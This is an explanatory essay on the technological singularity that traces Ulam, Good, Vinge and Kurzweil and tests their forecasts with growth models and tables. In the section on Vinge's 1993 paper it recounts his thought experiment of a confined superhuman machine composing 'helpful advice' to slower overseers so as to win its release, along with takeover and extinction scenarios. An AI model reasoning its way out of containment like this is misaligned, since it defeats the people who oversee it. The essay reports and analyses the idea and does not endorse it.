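# Kurzweil's technological singularity: the forecast, the promise of abundance and the critics

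## What the singularity means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for present-day humans to follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive by about 2030 and end the human era. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the idea to a far larger audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, that the singularity would follow in 2045, and that disease, poverty, scarcity and pollution would then disappear.

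People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by the word. It already had more than one meaning in mathematics and physics, and writers gave it others when they applied it to history.

### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. The usual example is 1/x. As x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.001, the value climbs from 1 to 10 to 1,000, and at zero it is undefined. Physicists use the word for places where a theory breaks down in a similar way. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Black Holes* explains that the theory gives infinite density in zero volume at the centre of a black hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a singularity more broadly, as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. A black hole also has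 an event horizon, a boundary that no light or signal can cross from the inside to reach an observer outside. Writers on technology have borrowed both the breakdown at the singularity and the limit on what can be seen past the horizon, often without saying which they mean.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) extended the idea of a singularity to human history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who had helped to found game theory and electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

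That sentence is the only evidence. Ulam gave it as his own paraphrase, without quotation marks, and did not say which of the two men had used the word. Later writers have been less careful. Kurzweil (2001), for example, printed the sentence in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* as von Neumann's own words. The sentence already appears in the draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, so it was at least not a late embellishment. That draft survives with the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958).

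"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity, but comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam did not say whether he intended the allusion. If he did, the phrase suggests a future that nobody can predict rather than a quantity that grows without end.

The sentence does not mention intelligent machines, which became part of the idea of the singularity through other sources. Vinge (1993) noticed this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

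### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British statistician with a long interest in thinking machines. In 1965 Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous takes only a few lines, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats it as the basic case for a singularity. It runs as follows:

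1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones again, and the cycle repeats.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations omit this condition, though Vinge included it.

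There is a gap between steps 3 and 4, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers closes the gap by pointing out that people designed the machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it designs better than people do, it can design something better than any machine people can design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

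Even so, a series can keep rising without rising far. Gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on can continue forever without adding up to more than one. Chalmers therefore makes the size of the increase a separate premise. He distinguishes AI at human level, AI+ that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, which exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ is a separate claim from the step from AI+ to AI++. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later disputed the idea that the gains would be sustained along the way.

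Good was less certain than the famous passage suggests. An earlier version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none existed. By 1965 he had weakened his forecast, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000.

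A related argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, concerns speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling, the programs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is exactly 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, which is a singularity in the full mathematical sense. Chalmers says that physics rules out the infinity, but he sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He also points out that speed could explode without intelligence, or intelligence without speed.

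### Three claims under one name

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to separate them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his division is still used.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, progress follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can date inventions in advance. The *event horizon* is the claim that minds better than human will make a future different in kind from anything people now imagine. In its strong form, nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a superior mind would take an equally good one. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's loop, in which each improvement to intelligence helps produce the next. In its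 strong form, the loop runs at the speed of electronics and goes far past human level before it meets any physical limit.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. If human researchers doubled the power of their tools every ten years for a century, change would accelerate without any machine designing its successor, and people could roughly predict the next decade from the trend. If a single superhuman mind appeared during a century of slow progress and could not improve itself, there would be no acceleration or intelligence explosion, yet people could not foresee what that mind would think of. If AI stagnated for fifty years until one program found out how to rewrite itself, and its builders had set it only to prove theorems, intelligence would explode without a long acceleration beforehand, and the builders would still know what the program would spend its time on.

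This last case shows a weakness in the strong event horizon claim. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have bet sensibly on the winner.

Yudkowsky argued that the three claims support one another in their mild versions but conflict in their strong ones. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes that such a world is predictable and that smarter designers will not change the trend. Kurzweil does something very similar when he writes that nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. He defends such forecasts by arguing that humans can think abstractly well enough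 to make meaningful statements about life after the Singularity. That may be true of broad statements, but it is harder to see how it could support a specific figure.

### The shapes of growth

Whether change keeps accelerating depends partly on which kind of curve it follows. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so the amount added is proportional to what is already there. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows as it approaches a limit. All three columns below start at 1. The linear quantity gains 1 per period, the exponential one doubles, and the S-curve almost doubles at first but has a ceiling of 100.

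| Period | Linear | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 98 |

The exponential and the S-curve are nearly the same up to period 4, and with ordinary measurement error nobody could tell which one the data followed. By period 12 they differ by a factor of more than forty. Much of the dispute over Kurzweil is about which curve technological progress will follow. He accepts that growth in any one technology levels off, but holds that another technology then continues the overall exponential trend.

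Exponential growth also tends to surprise people. Kurzweil's example is the early internet, which quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it also quadrupled in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and the effect was conspicuous.

None of the columns contains a singularity, however far one extends it, because an exponential is finite on every date and has no special point. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection in an essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near", and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, largely agreed. He wrote that the growth is smooth, that the singularity is not a discrete event, and that his metaphor had always been the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. Without a special point on the curve, a date such as 2045 has to come from a judgement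 about how much machine intelligence is enough to transform human life.

A quantity can reach infinity on a particular date only if the feedback is stronger. If the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the quantity, the quantity follows the formula C/(T − t), where t is the present date, T is a fixed future date and C is a constant. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, and the quantity grows without limit as t approaches T.

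In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a curve of almost exactly this form fitted 24 estimates of world population across nearly two thousand years. The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that they expected such growth because people, unlike bacteria, can think and so can find ways round the limits on their numbers. The fitted curve reached infinity in late 2026. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, a population that doubled about every 30 years in 1960 would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

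The real population stayed close to the curve until the 1990s and then fell below it. For the start of 2016, the formula gives about 17 billion people, but the world had about 7.5 billion. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day in the paper's title, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The passing of that day therefore does not itself refute the formula, but the slowdown in population growth already had. People went on inventing things but had fewer children, and a curve that had described two millennia of growth stopped fitting within about forty years of its publication.

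### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, introduced the term "singularity" in this sense in a 1983 opinion article, according to Chalmers. He used it again in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* and set out the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. Of the three claims, he mainly makes the one about unpredictability. He describes the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded". Superhuman intelligence would bring it about, and he thought this might arrive by any of four routes. He also describes a runaway of Good's kind, but chiefly to explain why nobody can predict what comes after the Singularity. Fast progress alone would not count. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

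Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist who has written about machine intelligence since the 1980s. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, ended with the emergence of machines more intelligent than people, and he later recalled that he had found it hard to see beyond that point. By 2001 he believed he could. His main claim is that technology grows exponentially, that the rate of growth is itself increasing, and that forecasters who take this acceleration seriously can date future developments. He treats intelligent machines that improve themselves as a later stage of the same acceleration. He and Vinge both use the word "singularity", but they disagree about whether anyone can describe what comes after it.

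Kurzweil's thesis combines a timeline, with human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and a promise that life afterwards will be free of disease, poverty, scarcity and pollution. A person can accept one and reject the other. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence at least as soon as Kurzweil did, but counted human extinction among the possible results. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty as potential benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race as a potential danger. Good thought in 1962 that intelligent machines would eliminate disease and thereby cause overpopulation. The promise might also come true a century late, or through slower progress without superintelligence. Records of computing power and tests of machines help in assessing the dates but are much less informative about abundance, which also depends on what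 people want, what the planet can sustain and who owns the machines.

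## Vinge's 1993 paper

Vinge gave *The Coming Technological Singularity* as a talk at a symposium in March 1993. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the organisers wanted new thinking about the science and technology that people would need to explore space over the next thousand years. Vinge predicted that the human era would end about thirty years into that period, and that people would no longer be in charge.

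Vinge based his forecast on one measured trend, in computer hardware. Most of the rest is analogy, as he acknowledged. He wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

### Four routes and a window

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence could arrive in four ways:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
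- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since one success would be enough. That reasoning works best if the routes can fail independently, but these are not entirely independent. The first three depend largely on better hardware. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the paper with comments he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) noted that the fourth also depends on it indirectly. A long stall in hardware progress would therefore delay all four.

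Computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades and showed no sign of stalling in 1993. Largely on that basis, Vinge expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making the same forecast for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He attached no probability to this and showed no calculation leading from the hardware trend to those dates.

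Vinge describes a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The researchers there disagreed about when computers would match the brain's raw power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

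Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months. A factor of 1,000 takes ten doublings, or 15 years, which puts parity in 2007. A factor of ten billion takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, which puts it in 2042. One unsettled question about neurons therefore moves the date by 35 years, longer than Vinge's entire window. Vinge also expected many false starts in the software, so he thought machines would become self-aware only when their hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If parity came near the end of Moravec's range, the event itself would fall after 2030.

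### The analogy with animals

Vinge argued that once minds better than human are driving progress, it will go much faster and will include the making of still better minds, as in Good's argument. He based this on a comparison with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, in which variations spread or disappear as the animals that carry them live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads, for example by imagining how a bridge might fall down before they build it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

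The economist Robin Hanson (1998), replying to Vinge on a mailing list, thought the timing was the radical part of Vinge's forecast. In Hanson's view, most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants, given a billion years, might create superhuman minds and a world we cannot picture. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the unimaginable world perhaps a few years later. Hanson read Vinge's analogy as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he asked by how much.

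Vinge gave no figure. Faster simulation speeds up only the thinking part of progress, and a trial of an anti-ageing drug in mice still has to wait for the mice to age. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview with a Stone Age version of the analogy, in which even Palaeolithic hunters changed their methods far faster than their prey could evolve. The analogy makes a good point about relative speed but doesn't provide a number of years.

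The exchange with Hanson also clarified Vinge's view of what lies beyond the Singularity. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), Vinge had called everything beyond it "completely unknowable". Hanson reported that by 1998 Vinge had settled for "qualitatively less understandable". The milder wording fits Vinge's position better. He wanted people to try to steer towards one outcome and away from another, and they would have no grounds for doing so if nobody could know anything about the outcome.

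### Fast minds and different minds

Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining what they produced. Vinge asked his audience to imagine the machine's position. You are locked in your house with a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. In a little over five minutes of their time, you would have a decade to compose "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

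Vinge called a mind that thinks as a human does, only faster, *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of being a dog. Solomonoff's speed explosion alone would produce only the weak kind. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured fast humans. He thought the strong kind was the better guide to the future, though he admitted it was hard to say what such a mind would be like.

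The other way to keep control was to build rules into the machine, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

If neither method worked, humans might become extinct, and Vinge thought there might be even more frightening possibilities. People keep animals for many purposes, and a superhuman civilisation would still have jobs for minds of about human ability. Some might do nothing but process signals inside a larger mind. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person in a mental hospital today. Against this he could offer only a rule he remembered from Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He said most of his friends did not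 believe in it because it is hard to explain what the stronger party would gain.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and that a country that forbids the next advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. Progress would therefore continue even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat. He still held this view in 2008, when he told Orban that suppression usually leaves a technology in the hands of elites or the military.

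This explains well why no competitor wants to stop alone, but it is less convincing when all the governments involved believe the danger is real. An advance is an advantage only while its owner remains in control, and by Vinge's account the last step takes control away from everyone. A government that knew which step was the last would gain nothing by taking it. The best reply on his behalf is that nobody would know. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Competitors who cannot tell which step is the last may each take one more profitable step. Even so, he did not consider an agreement under which rivals inspect one another, and his argument is weaker wherever the work is expensive and hard to hide.

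Vinge thought people could still influence the singularity. He compared it to a large avalanche set off by something small. He argued that the people who start it can choose some of its initial conditions, although it may not be clear which choices are right.

### Signs that it was not coming

Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. If neurons turned out to be far more powerful than expected, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

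Ten years later he thought that he had missed the strongest objection, which was software. Engineers might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. In the 2003 comments Vinge put this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. The counterpoint holds that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power:

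effectiveness of software = k × log(power of hardware)

If a thousandfold gain in hardware brings a certain improvement in software, the next equal improvement takes another thousandfold gain. Software then improves linearly while hardware grows exponentially, and no runaway would happen however long the hardware trend lasted. Vinge suggested watching the fate of large software projects and attempts to "teach" machines or grow them on biological models instead of programming them line by line.

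In two talks, Vinge developed the idea that the Singularity might not happen. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised programmers not to believe any extrapolation of a trend, "however sophisticated", and to prepare several scenarios instead. Hardware growth collapses in one of his scenarios, levels off in another, and continues to the Singularity only in a third. The advice is odd because his own dates came from a trend, and it separates him from Kurzweil, who treats the trend as the reason to believe the forecast.

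Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, devoted his talk to futures without a Singularity. In his scenario for 2040, it has still not arrived. Huge software projects have failed so badly that buyers no longer want faster chips, manufacturers have slowed down, and Moore's law has ended although physics would allow further progress. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams and sketched three futures that might follow. In one, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns. In the Golden Age, population declines peacefully and everyone comes to enjoy a high standard of living. In the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. His main recommendation was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, starting with at least a tenfold cut in the cost of reaching orbit.

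But he still called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome for the near future. The qualifier limits the comparison to futures that are not catastrophes, and leaves open how likely a catastrophe is.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or contain superhuman machines, so he looked for a safer route to superhuman intelligence. He called it *intelligence amplification*, or IA, which meant raising human ability through computers and networks. He thought IA was very likely easier to achieve than AI because it builds on humans, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. It was also under way, mostly unnoticed. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

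Vinge's proposals were mostly practical. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, and interfaces that did not tie people to one spot. He thought the internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, was advancing fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else. A direct link to the brain carrying 100 bits per second, he wrote, would already help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes precisely in a system whose fine structure nobody yet knew.

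Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer, but he admitted that it had not. Amplifying individuals would create what one of his readers called "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led humans to see competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that evolved from a predator. Vinge came to doubt the usual intuition that a superhuman person would be less alarming than a superhuman machine.

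Vinge later looked for ways to reduce the danger. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, argued for encouraging public research on intelligence amplification (IA), since nobody could ban secret military research, and for letting as many people as possible benefit from IA. Vinge (2010) added that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because people are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it might also come gradually.

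### The best outcome

In the last part of the paper, Vinge imagined a future in which everything goes well. Humans become their own successors, those who prefer not to change are treated kindly, and people can live as long as the universe allows. He then asked whether anyone could really want this.

His first difficulty is immortality. A mind that never grows cannot live forever in any interesting sense, since after a few thousand years it would resemble a tape loop, but one that keeps growing will eventually be so much larger than the original that it may feel no kinship with it. Talking to Kelly, he compared a person to a thimble of indigo dye. In a bathtub the dye leaves the water fairly blue, and some blue remains when the bathtub is poured into a swimming pool, but by the end of time the dye has been diluted in the Atlantic.

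The self raises a second problem. People's minds stay separate because speech and writing are slow. Strongly superhuman minds could communicate much faster, copy parts of themselves, merge those parts, and grow or shrink to suit a task. It would then be hard to say how many individuals there were. Vinge thought that ordinary notions of good and evil would not fit such a world because they assume separate, unchanging minds with slow connections between them. He suspected that some ethical principles would survive, perhaps including rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

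*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts how Kurzweil told an audience in 2024 that, by 2029, diligent people would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed, and that some of those present would live for five hundred years. That figure does not contradict Vinge, whose tape loop begins to matter only after a few thousand years. But Kurzweil presents long life as a benefit, while Vinge grants that it may be possible but doubts that the person who lived that long would still be the one who had wanted to.

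Vinge promised almost nothing about material life in the paper, and he did not predict that the Singularity would end disease, poverty or pollution. He wrote that if the Singularity failed to happen, the world would probably look like a golden age, with powerful computers and an end to progress. In his 2007 talk, he described a future without superintelligence in which everyone had a high standard of living.

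### How fast it would happen

Vinge's later hopes depended mostly on the speed of the transition. A *soft takeoff* takes years or decades, which gives people time to plan, while a *hard takeoff* is over within perhaps a hundred hours. In his September 2005 talk, he listed Kurzweil's book among the soft versions and saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but very few in a hard one. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states.

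It is less clear how likely he thought this was. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* presented a hard takeoff as what he expected, and quoted his description of an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. But in his interview with Orban that year, he said only that it was imaginable, and that most of his friends found it terribly unlikely. His evidence was the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he recalled, reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about twenty minutes. The comparison supports his case less than he wanted, because a worm spreads by copying something that already works, while a mind that improves itself has to discover something new at every step.

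Moravec had raised a different doubt in 1982. He agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because he thought someone who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible. "I intend to ride that curve," he told Vinge. Vinge later conceded that his claims about unintelligibility might not matter if people became smarter along the way.

In 2010 Vinge also changed his main analogy from the rise of humans to the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of many complex forms of life about half a billion years ago. The new analogy suggests many kinds of new mind instead of one successor species. He saw a modest role for ordinary people in such a world as a backup, which superhuman minds should be glad to have because disasters can happen to anybody.

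### The window in December 2026

Vinge never changed his dates. In 2003 he called them still reasonable, and in 2010 he told friends who asked that the Singularity was on schedule. Danaylov (2012) quoted him as holding the same position he had held in 1993. In Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018) he said he would be surprised not to see superhuman intelligence by 2030, if it was possible at all and no catastrophe ended civilisation first. Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024) reported that he died on 20 March 2024.

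The warning signs Vinge described for the early 2000s did not appear on time. By 2010 the fastest computers were performing more than a thousand trillion operations per second, and he judged that hardware was still following Moravec's curve. Software had worried him more. Progress there came through one of the paths he had told people to watch, as the leading AI systems learn their abilities from examples rather than being programmed line by line. His guess that amplifying humans would be much easier than building AI looks wrong so far, because machines have advanced much faster than the human brain or its connections to them.

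Forecasters now disagree about whether the rest will follow in time. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, well within Vinge's window, because AI is increasingly automating AI research. The economist John Quiggin (2026) is doubtful, and in *The Singularity has been postponed* he compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be twenty years away. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely untouched than that it would take over the economy, though he added that no one could tell for sure. His argument depends on whether demand for computing will grow fast enough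 to repay investors. It is only indirectly relevant to Vinge's forecast, because a machine could surpass every human mind and still lose its owners money.

Whether the forecast comes true also depends on which of Vinge's descriptions is used. In the 1993 paper he wrote of "greater than human intelligence" without specifying in which abilities. In his talks of 2007 and 2010 he was stricter, describing creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A system that outdoes the best mathematicians but not the best novelists, generals or nurses might meet the first description but plainly not the second.

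## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge treated the steady improvement of computer hardware as a fact that might or might not last. Kurzweil tried to explain it with his law of accelerating returns, which he set out in a 2001 essay and again in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He saw the hardware trend as one case of a pattern that runs through the whole history of life and technology. If the law holds, the trend should outlast any particular kind of chip.

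### Feedback and paradigms

Kurzweil treats biological evolution and technology as evolutionary processes in which each stage produces methods that help create the next, so progress speeds up. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record successful designs and build on them. Kurzweil (2004) notes in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers to design new ones and work out many of the details. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds progress further. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

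Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. The twenty-first century would then bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the first 100 years' worth would take only 25 years. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + … + 10 × 1,024 = 20,460. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years of progress, and the first 100 years' worth takes 30 years. The bigger problem is that nobody can check how many years of progress a century contained. Kurzweil says that evolution accumulates "order", meaning information that fits a purpose, but he offers no way to measure it. The law can be tested only on things that can be counted, such as calculations per second.

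Kurzweil accepts that any one method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. Transistors, which were already sold in portable radios, then replaced the tubes. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to be the next paradigm.

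A series of S-curves does not necessarily add up to an exponential. Suppose each paradigm lasts 20 years. If each one multiplies performance by a thousand, performance doubles about every two years on average for as long as new paradigms keep arriving. If the gains are a thousandfold, then a hundredfold, then tenfold, the series flattens into one large S-curve. Kurzweil's law therefore holds only if each new paradigm multiplies performance by about as much as the one before it.

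Kurzweil argues that technology will keep growing exponentially because the resources it draws on, the tools it has already produced and the variety of human ideas and markets, are not close to running out. Rabbits in a new habitat, by contrast, multiply only until they run short of food and space. He expects the physical limits of matter and energy to constrain this growth only in a couple of centuries.

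### A model of computing power

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With constants a and b, the model says:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Kurzweil assumes that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their power. If a and b are the two constants of proportionality, then dV/dt = abV, so power grows exponentially as V = V₀e^(kt), where V₀ is the starting value and k = ab.

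Kurzweil calls the first line conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. Exponential growth depends more on the second line. If the rate of knowledge growth were proportional only to the square root of V, so that quadrupling the power only doubled the rate, V would grow roughly with the square of time rather than exponentially.

He then adds N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially on its own. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V. If r is the growth rate of V at the start and n is the growth rate of spending, the solution is:

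V = V₀ × exp[(r/n) × (e^(nt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential. The growth rate of V at time t is re^(nt), which is proportional to spending, so the doubling time of computing power halves each time spending doubles.

The essay gives a different solution, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), where the C's are constants. Because the two exponents multiply, this is a constant raised to the power t². Kurzweil calls it a double exponential, but its growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage, so in the long run it falls far behind a true double exponential.

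Neither formula reaches infinity on any date, and in the same essay Kurzweil says that growth rates remain finite, though extraordinarily large.

A small change to the model would make V infinite in a finite time. If spending rose in proportion to computing power, because better computers earn more money, instead of following its own exponential, dV/dt would be proportional to V², the law that von Foerster fitted to world population. More generally, if dV/dt is proportional to V^(1+B) and B is greater than zero, V reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. The table starts each case at V = 1 and 3 per cent growth a year.

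| B | V after 30 years | V after 60 years | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | never |
| 0 (exponential) | 2.5 | 6.0 | never |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | about 4,300 | in year 61 |
| 1 | 10 | – | in year 33 |

A contributor to the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimated the value 0.55 for world economic output since 10,000 BCE, so it describes something much broader than computing.

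Critics sometimes misstate Kurzweil's law. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes him to mean that progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5. By the fifteenth step, less than 28 years on, a doubling takes about eight hours, which Bess rightly calls absurd. But intervals that keep halving imply infinite progress by a fixed date. If the rate of progress instead doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress at the starting rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which resembles halving only for the first couple of steps. The fifteenth block takes about eleven months and ends 44 years after the start.

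### The fitted curve

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and gave a formula that matches their calculations per second (cps) for each $1,000 of cost:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion calculations per second. The same formula gives the doubling times below.

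| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil estimates that one human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that ten billion brains perform 2 × 10²⁶. The formula reaches those levels in 2023 and 2049, the years he names.

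The date for ten billion brains depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A formula with t² in the exponent can match Kurzweil's in 1900, 1950 and 2000 and stay within a factor of about 1.5 of it throughout the twentieth century. By 2049 it is lower by a factor of nearly 3,000, and it reaches ten billion brains in 2060. If growth continued at its rate in 2000, the date would be 2067. In both cases, the date for a single brain moves only to 2027. The twentieth-century record supports the claim that the growth rate rose, but it can hardly show that the rate rose exponentially.

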